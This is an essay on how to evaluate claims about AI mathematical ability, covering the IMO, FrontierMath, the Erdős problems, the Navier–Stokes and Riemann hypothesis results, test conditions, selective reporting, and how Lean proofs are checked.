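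Of the 666 students, seven had perfect scores and 55 won gold. The machines did not beat every human contestant, because those seven tied with them at 42, the maximum score. The threshold for gold was 29, six points lower than in 2025. Because the meaning of "gold-medal level" changes from year to year, a claim about the IMO should give the points and the year.

An examination also cannot measure how far a contestant's ability extends beyond a perfect score. The best machines gained seven points from 2025 to 2026, which brought them to the maximum, so they could not have gained more.

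### FrontierMath and its corrections

FrontierMath's questions are much harder, but only the final answers are checked. Expert mathematicians wrote the questions, and Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, runs the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days. The most difficult set, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

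These two scores come from different versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. The changelog lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in the easier tiers, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, for a total of 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, and 43 problems remain after the removals.

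If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a solver who got everything right would have scored only 31 out of 50, or 62%. Such errors lower the scores of good solvers much more than those of poor ones, but they can't account for most of the rise. A score of 5% on 50 problems is two or three correct answers. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved three, all among the 31 sound problems, it would have scored less than 10% on those. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left model rankings broadly similar.

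Anyone who cites an OpenAI model's score on FrontierMath should add that OpenAI funds the project. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has access to their statements and solutions. This access makes prior exposure harder to rule out than if only Epoch had seen the questions, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model on them.

It is also unclear which people the machine should be compared with. In March 2025 Epoch received $70,000 for improvements that included a tournament to establish a human baseline, according to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025). The result would depend heavily on the rules. A number theorist might solve a number theory problem in a day and make no progress on one in algebraic geometry. FrontierMath covers most major branches of mathematics, so I expect no single person to come close to 97.6%, but a large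 enough group of specialists might if given a few weeks.

### The same contestants under different rules

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, objected in July 2025 to treating the capability of AI as a single quantity. He wrote that a tool's capability varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance it gets and on how people report the results.

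Tao illustrated this with a team of six human students. Under the normal rules, each student works alone with pen and paper for four and a half hours on each of two days. He then imagined a team leader who changes the format. She might give the students several days for each problem, or rewrite the problems in a form they find easier. She might let them use computer algebra, textbooks and the internet, or have all six work together and steer them away from dead ends. She could collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best. If none was good, she could withdraw the team and never mention that it had taken part.

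In every version, the students write the solutions themselves. But students who would not have won bronze under the normal rules might win gold under some of the others, even though their mathematical ability has not changed. Tao concluded that we should be wary of comparing machines with people, or with each other, unless somebody other than the competitors has set the test method.

Some of these changes had already happened at the 2024 IMO, where two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems, enough for silver. People had translated the problems into a formal language for them, as Willison recalls on his blog, and the systems took two to three days. A report that a machine had reached silver-medal level would be accurate, but no student took the exam under those conditions.

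### What repeated tries can and cannot do

The effect of submitting only the best solution can be calculated. Suppose a solver has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of failing once is 0.95, and the chance of failing 64 times in a row is 0.95^64, which is about 0.04. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96.

With enough independent attempts, a solver that nearly always fails can become nearly certain to succeed at least once without learning anything. Even with only the six students on Tao's team, if each had an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would solve it is about 26%.

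Repeated tries help only if someone can recognise the right answer. If each try has a 5% chance of success, about three out of 64 will be right on average, but a solver that must submit one and picks it at random still has a 5% chance. Taking the most common answer works if the wrong answers are all different, but they often agree. On the problem about regions in a circle, ten tries might give the answer predicted by the doubling pattern and outvote three that found 256. For a formal proof, Lean can check each attempt, so a machine can try thousands of times and keep the one that passes. In a written-proof examination, somebody has to read all 64 attempts or trust the solver to mark its own work.

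The calculation also assumes that the solver has the same chance on every problem. Imagine two solvers that each score 5% on a test of 100 problems. The first has a 5% chance on each problem, while the second always solves the same five and never the other 95. With 64 tries at each problem and a reliable way to spot success, the first would solve about 96 problems and the second would still solve five. Because both can get the same score on a single run, a tester who wants to know how many problems a solver would solve with more tries has to run some of them again.

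Reporting only the successful competitors has the same effect as reporting only the successful tries. If ten companies all follow the rules, each has a 10% chance of a perfect score, and only the successful ones announce their results, the chance that the public hears of at least one perfect score is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

### The conditions a claim has to state

A claim that a machine solves problems as well as people do should therefore come with eight pieces of information. The table gives them for the 2025 IMO, where people have examined the conditions more closely than usual. Scientific American describes OpenAI's conditions, and Willison quotes Google's.

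| Condition | Students | OpenAI's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Each other | The students | The students |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the official limit |
| Money | Irrelevant during the examination | IMO could not check the computing used | IMO could not check the computing used |
| Number of tries | One script for each problem | Unknown | Unknown |
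| Tools | Pen and paper | None, and no internet | None, and no internet |
| Human help | None during the examination | None, by OpenAI's account | General hints in its instructions |
| Prior exposure | Years of practice on old problems | Training on a vast amount of text | The same, plus a selected set of good solutions |
| Who selects what is shown | The organisers, who publish every score | OpenAI | Google chose to enter; the IMO certified the score |

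The time limit may be the least fair condition in the table, even though it looks like the fairest. A student works alone for four and a half hours, while a company could run a thousand copies of a model in that time. Tao compared this to putting the students in a machine where months or years pass for them while only an afternoon passes outside. It makes more sense to state the amount of computing, or its cost, than the number of hours alone.

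Prior exposure is the hardest condition to state exactly. The IMO problems were new, so their solutions were not in any model's training data, but a new problem can closely resemble an old one. Students also benefit from such resemblances, which is why their coaches choose old problems for practice. In practice, anyone making a claim about a model can state when the problems became public and when the model's training data ended.

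Most announcements leave out the full test conditions, although these can be stated in one sentence. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes a separate collection of unsolved problems, states that each model gets four runs at every problem, can produce up to a million tokens (fragments of words) per run, and can use Python, a command line and web search.

### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

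The clearest example so far of fixing the conditions in advance is *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test on open problems. Solving an open problem is theorem proving, but the conditions matter in the same way as in problem solving. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

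Their reasons for building the test overlap with the table above. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao had complained that companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, and leave unclear how much people helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

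Each of the five models had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had Lean, Python, a computer algebra system and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet and no human help. No solution to any of the problems was known in August 2026, so no model trained before then could have memorised one. Four models solved nothing. The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, disproving problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247.

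Some of Astra's attempts exceeded the $300 limit because the program that tracked spending used an older model's prices. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, which were about twice as high, so attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra had also disproved problem 1, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed that result from the score, which would otherwise have been 3 out of 68. They admit that the correction isn't perfect, because the running total shown to Astra was too low, and an accurate total might have changed how it worked.

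They then tried again, less systematically and with a larger budget for each attempt. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that this is not a benchmark score, because the budgets, set-up and number of attempts varied. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost per solution in the original run at roughly $10,000. Across all attempts, it was about $44,000.

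The repeated attempts show which of the two imaginary solvers Astra resembles. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two out of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one out of three each. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. If each of those attempts had a 5% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures would be about 1 in 7,000, so Astra's real chance on most of these problems, at these budgets, must be well below 5%. Extra attempts helped with three problems, but they would probably have to be far more numerous, or much longer, to help with the rest.

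Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and machines together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The share solved is therefore 3% if one counts a single attempt for $300, 7% if one counts every attempt that Epoch made with one model, and 25% if one counts every solution by anyone, using any method. All three percentages are correct, but only the first can be compared with another model's score.

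The fixed conditions may also make Astra look worse than it is, because it had to write each proof in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model that found a similar argument might spend its $300 long before it finished writing the proof in Lean, and it would then score zero, the same as a model that had no idea how to solve the problem.

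### Equal conditions are also a choice

One objection is that mathematicians don't work under examination conditions either. They spend years on a problem, read other people's papers, use computers, ask colleagues, and try many approaches before publishing the one that worked. On this view, if a machine's result doesn't count because it made 64 attempts, a mathematician who discarded 63 failed attempts shouldn't get much credit either. Forbidding tools and repeated attempts would then handicap the machine in a way that would seem absurd for a person.

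No set of conditions is neutral. The rules of the IMO exist to make a contest fair among teenagers, who write at about the same speed and can each work on only one problem at a time. They were not designed to compare a teenager with a data centre. A machine given the same time as a student can still run in parallel, and giving both the same money leaves open whether to count the cost of training the model or of bringing up the student. Not every difference in conditions affects the result, though. In an earlier test on other open conjectures, neither a library of papers nor a more elaborate set-up had improved accuracy, but Adamczewski and Bloom still gave their models both.

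The conditions still need to be stated, because their importance depends on what someone wants to know. The professor's 63 drafts matter little to someone who only wants the theorem, but a lot to someone estimating how long she will take over the next one. A company deciding whether to pay for proofs should ask what a correct one costs, and it can ignore the number of tries as long as Lean checks the proofs. A teacher who wants to know whether a student understands induction should take away the calculator and look at a single attempt. Someone who infers a machine's intelligence from its score is asking a question closer to the teacher's, but usually has only the kind of figure the company would use.

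If they can afford it, testers can vary one condition at a time instead of choosing a single set of conditions. They could run the same model on the same problems with budgets of $30, $300 and $3,000, and give mathematicians an afternoon, a week and a month. If the machine was ahead after an afternoon and the mathematicians were ahead after a month, the question of which is better at solving problems would have no single answer, but anyone could look up the answer for the amount of time they had.

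## Testing whether a machine can prove new theorems

An open problem has no known solution that could have leaked to the machine. The examiner therefore has no answer to compare with the machine's, and someone has to judge the proof itself. To say that a machine proved a new theorem is to make four claims: that the statement is the one people meant to prove, that the argument is correct, that nobody had proved the statement before, and that the machine did the work rather than its users or the papers it had read.

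A result can pass three of these tests and fail the other. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed. Finding that work was useful, but other people had already proved the theorems.

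### Questions with unpublished answers

First Proof, a test that a group of mathematicians ran in February 2026, tried to ensure that answers would be new by using ten problems whose solutions the group had found but not published. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that entrants had a week, and that OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs all tried. His immediate conclusion was that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. OpenAI, which ran an internal model on all ten problems, notes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least a couple had been open for years before being solved, and that it is hard to tell whether an attempt is correct without expert review.

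Strictly speaking, First Proof tests problem solving, because the people who set the problems already knew the answers. But the solver has no published solution to copy, so the task is nearly the same as proving a new theorem. The main difference is that the solver knows someone has already solved the problem. Setting solved problems also means that the markers have already thought hard about each one, and that the competitors do not choose the problems, so their failures count as well as their successes.

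Ten problems are too few to measure a machine's success rate precisely. If a machine solved five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such problems would run from about 19% to 81%.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made about 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. A 10 × 10 square grid with unit spacing, for example, has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements that give somewhat more pairs than a grid like this as *n* grows, but he conjectured that none gives many more. Specifically, for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough.

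No single arrangement can refute this, because the conjecture does not restrict small *n*. A disproof needs a fixed exponent above 1, larger and larger arrangements that all beat it, and a proof that they do. Gowers explained the machines' success with counterexamples as guessing until one guess worked, but the model could not have found this disproof by guessing alone.

OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians and published their reactions, some of which the blog techbargains6 (2026) quotes. Gowers called it a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that excited him in itself, and not just as a sign of what was coming. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* adds that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. These reactions are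 good evidence that the result was new and difficult, but weaker evidence that the model worked autonomously, since outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's description of how it had worked.

In August, OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company initially said that no one had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. But Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof can therefore be new even if its best idea comes from earlier work.

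Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution, but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If one attempt in 50 succeeded, each solution would really have cost up to $100,000.

### A fluid with an outside push

On 8 September OpenAI announced a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

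∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity, and *f* is any outside force on the fluid. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems.

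The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. According to statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force. According to C and D, the flow fails to stay smooth for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. Its example is a vortex that starts from rest, spirals inwards and stretches while its total energy stays finite.

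A and C can both be true, because A concerns a fluid with no outside force acting on it. OpenAI's result therefore answered the official question without settling whether such a fluid can blow up. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* says that most mathematicians ignored the route through a force and studied the unforced fluid. OpenAI had proved the statement it named, C, but many people who read that "Navier–Stokes" had been solved would have had A in mind. In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

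According to OpenAI, its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set their newest model to work on all the open ones. They used many copies of it as agents that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message each other. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups received statements A and B and others C and D, so nobody had told the system which answer was right. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours first found a blow-up with no outside force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

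The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

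If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for about 100 years in total. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* gives OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

By this account, people chose the problem, moved resources and passed ideas between groups, while the agents produced the mathematics. The people's role was roughly that of the head of a large laboratory, and few people would say that the head alone had proved the theorem. But a machine that needed this direction has not shown that it can direct such work itself.

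### The dispute over credit

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster released proofs of blow-up with a smooth force for three sets of equations, including Euler. He and Alpöge had obtained the proofs with help from several companies' models. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had turned to Navier–Stokes only after hearing about their work, and had twice asked him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says that it offered a joint announcement and that it recognises that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first.

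The hardest question to settle is whether OpenAI's model benefited from the pair's private work. They had used OpenAI's tools, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says that Buckmaster's statement appears to raise this possibility. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and that nobody had looked up any user's data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. OpenAI also points out that its proofs differ greatly from theirs and that its Euler result needs no force. This is decent evidence against copying, but the model could still have picked up a hint in training, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

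OpenAI admits that the rumour prompted its effort. A rumour of success is valuable because a company can use it to decide where spending millions of dollars might be worthwhile. Willison quotes Tao, who worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions if a rumour alone could prompt a massive machine effort to finish the work first.

There is much less doubt about the published sources. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building blow-ups from an infinite cascade of layers, each harmless by itself. The layers' combined force was too rough to meet the prize rules. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this strategy and still had to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

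All mathematicians build on other people's work, and they still get credit for proving a theorem when the strategy came from an earlier paper. The agents also took a step that the two pioneers had not managed. But this case is evidence about whether machines can complete a strategy, not whether they can invent one.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Reports of the release give different totals because they count different things. The manuscripts form 372 families, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. A family has about two manuscripts on average, so saying that the model solved 722 problems counts many of them twice. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts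 the next day, which left the 719 that Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, which is probably closer to a count of manuscripts because it is nearly twice the number of families.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, but the 372 families don't amount to a 9% success rate. A family isn't the same unit as a problem, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the company published only the results it judged significant. The model might have solved many more problems that nobody thought worth reporting. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de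 IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A sign error caused the three withdrawals by invalidating an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with spotting the sign error. The three withdrawals in one day give only a minimum for the error rate, because most of the manuscripts had not been independently checked.

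About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. With one main result per family, that is roughly 156 with a machine-checked proof and 216 without. Sutherland expected most of the papers to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

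The release is also the main evidence for what a machine can do from a single prompt. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of its chatbot. If so, these results depended much less on human steering than the Navier–Stokes result did. But the company published neither the prompts nor the model's name, although an advisory group it had set up recommended disclosing both. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

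Some mathematicians also suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with the questions, because a few were extremely specific or went against what experts believed. That would be impressive, but it would make the results less useful as a test of proving, since a machine that chooses its own questions can choose ones it can answer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The next problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could suspect was chosen because it was easy for a machine. In 1859 Riemann studied where the zeta function is zero for complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

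The zeros matter because they control how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Below a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* is at most √*x* log *x*/(8π) for *x* above a few thousand. At a trillion, the error would be at most about 1.1 million, and the formula also applies to numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which would give a much weaker guarantee.

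On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note saying that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He wrote that the method also settled the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. He posted about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of an ordinary paper. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

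Many reports also say that the proof fills 250,000 pages. In his note, Alpöge wrote that posting a huge, unreadable text would have been inappropriate, and added in a footnote that he had tried it for fun and passed 250,000 pages. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for the figure, calling it a joke, so it is not a reliable length for the proof. The counts of lines and files come from the release, and anyone can check them.

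The note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov found a new way to prove a similar statement in function fields, a simpler setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

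Mathematicians call these repeats multiplicity, and they detect it by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so this approach to the original hypothesis had been blocked. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. He had steered the work towards this setting, using two ideas that already worked in a simplified version of the problem. Claude then proposed that the chain should be about √*X* lifts long for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

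The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to a timeline that Claude compiled. thezvi takes the timeline's first entry, the "Stepanov determinant", to refer to OpenAI's announcement of the same day. If that is right, OpenAI's machine supplied part of the starting point for another company's machine.

### What the checks rule out

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in a joint declaration, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes. They could do this in a day because they only had to rule out a short list of ways a Lean file can be misleading, rather than read 17 million lines.

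An author writing a proof in Lean can use the placeholder `sorry` to leave a gap to fill later, or can write a step that does not follow. The checkers compiled all 175,187 files, and Sutherland published a log showing that Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that applies the rules of logic, had accepted them. This rules out logical gaps, provided that the kernel works and nobody has added an assumption.

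**A hidden assumption.** Lean accepts the following two lines without complaint:

```lean
axiom trust_me : RiemannHypothesis
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := trust_me
```

The first line assumes the hypothesis and the second "proves" it from that assumption. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and here the list would include `trust_me`. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics in Lean routinely uses.

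**The wrong statement.** An author could prove something easier and call it the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained this definition:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Lean, the statement is that if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean has to assign it one. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

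The comparison is useful only if the definition in Mathlib is correct. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. Their project also used the library's theory of zeta and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes, and a serious mistake in the definitions would probably have caused problems in that proof. A person still has to check whether the definition matches what Riemann meant, but this only requires reading four lines and having some knowledge of what `riemannZeta` stands for.

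The proof checker Lean has had bugs, and a 17-million-line proof by a machine might accidentally exploit one. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written separately in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also checked an inert export, a copy containing only the logical content, so that malicious code in the original files could not tamper with the result.

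Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The checks cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the closest relatives of the zeta function, but not similar conjectures about wider classes of functions.

After these checks, it would be unreasonable to doubt the theorem merely because a machine helped to write the proof. There is also little doubt that the theorem is new, because number theorists would have noticed an earlier proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a separate draft, written without AI, but had not finished it. The certificate is not evidence for or against the fourth claim, because Lean would have accepted the same files whether Alpöge, Claude or anyone else had written them.

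The Clay Institute applies a different standard. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. It still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. In December IBTimes Australia reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, who had earlier called the announcement historic, said that the rules dated from before AI. The delay therefore does not indicate that the institute has found a mistake.

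### One prompt and six weeks of guidance

Alpöge's account is the best evidence of who did what. He said he had been planning for this problem since his student days, and he chose the direction. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

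Alpöge's admission that he does not yet understand the argument supports Claude's share of the credit better than praise would, because it means he can't have supplied the argument himself. Some of its ingredients may have come from the literature, but apparently Alpöge did not combine them. However, he is an Anthropic employee, his note appeared in the week the company's shares began trading, and outsiders have only his description of the conversations. He called the timing horrible and said that the cynical explanation was false.

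It is unclear whether Claude could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. In August, Anthropic described a result that began with a staff member's open-ended request about the hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but as a by-product it increased the share of zeros known to lie where Riemann predicted. Three months later, with Alpöge guiding it, Claude found a full proof. His guidance may explain the difference, but the model may also have changed in the meantime, the second effort lasted six weeks, and OpenAI's October results had appeared.

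The work on fluids, by contrast, suggests that much of the acceleration in progress came from the machines. Buckmaster said that progress had been slow for most of a year before he and Alpöge obtained their main results in August. The same two people worked on the problem throughout, but the models they used improved. This isn't conclusive, because the pair had also done a good deal of groundwork during the slow months.

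A proof from a single prompt is stronger evidence of what the machine can do alone, provided that the prompt contains no hint and the report includes the failures. If the proof took six weeks of guidance, it is evidence of what a person and a machine can do together, possibly on a much harder problem. A company that had only the October results could say that its model often works unaided, but couldn't infer that it would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's result alone doesn't show that a typical number theorist with Claude would do nearly as well, because Alpöge may be an exceptionally good guide.

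The objection that successes were selectively reported is strong against the August and October lists but weak against the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis had been famous for more than 150 years, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, noted that people had named its proof in advance as a warning sign. Undisclosed failures elsewhere, however many, would not make the proof less of an achievement, though they would affect estimates of how often to expect another.

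Anthropic could measure the effect of guidance by taking the version of Claude that Alpöge used, removing its internet access, and running it on the hypothesis many times. Some runs would get only the statement, some would also get the toy version of the problem, and others would get each of Alpöge's suggestions at the point where he made it. If the runs with the toy version succeeded and those with only the statement failed, his choice of direction was essential. Other number theorists could guide further runs to show how much depends on Alpöge in particular. The experiment has to use models trained before 20 November 2026, because the proof may be in the training data of later ones. Only Anthropic can run it on an internal version of Claude.

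## Testing whether a proof has been followed

Lean accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before he could fully explain it. Whether he had followed his own proof depends on what "follow" means. It can mean checking that every step is valid. It can also mean grasping the strategy well enough to say why it works and what each part is for, or being able to use the argument by explaining it to someone else, shortening it or applying it to another problem. People often acquire these abilities together, but they can have one without the others.

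### Checking, grasping and using

Henri Poincaré wrote that most people who study a proof want to know whether its steps are correct and also why they come in one order rather than another. Avigad (2026) quotes him in *Mathematical Understanding* and adds that mathematicians often feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it.

Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2012) turned this distinction into examination questions in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*. Three of their seven kinds of question concern the meaning, logical role and justification of particular statements in the proof. The other four require the reader to summarise the whole proof, divide it into parts, illustrate it with an example, and apply its method elsewhere. They wrote the model for students, but the same questions work for professors and machines.

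A variant of Euclid's proof shows how such a test would work. It proves that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. For any finite list of such primes, multiplying their product by 4 and subtracting 1 gives a number, *N*, that also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. No prime on the list divides *N*. Since *N* is odd, each of its prime factors leaves a remainder of 1 or 3. A product of numbers that leave 1 also leaves 1, so *N* must have at least one prime factor that leaves 3, and that prime is not on the list.

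An examiner could test whether readers can check a proof by giving them several versions of this one, some with a faulty line. One version might say that *N* itself is always prime, which is false because 4 × 3 × 7 × 11 − 1 is 923, or 13 × 71. The score has to count both the errors a reader misses and the sound lines she rejects, since a reader who rejects every line will catch every error.

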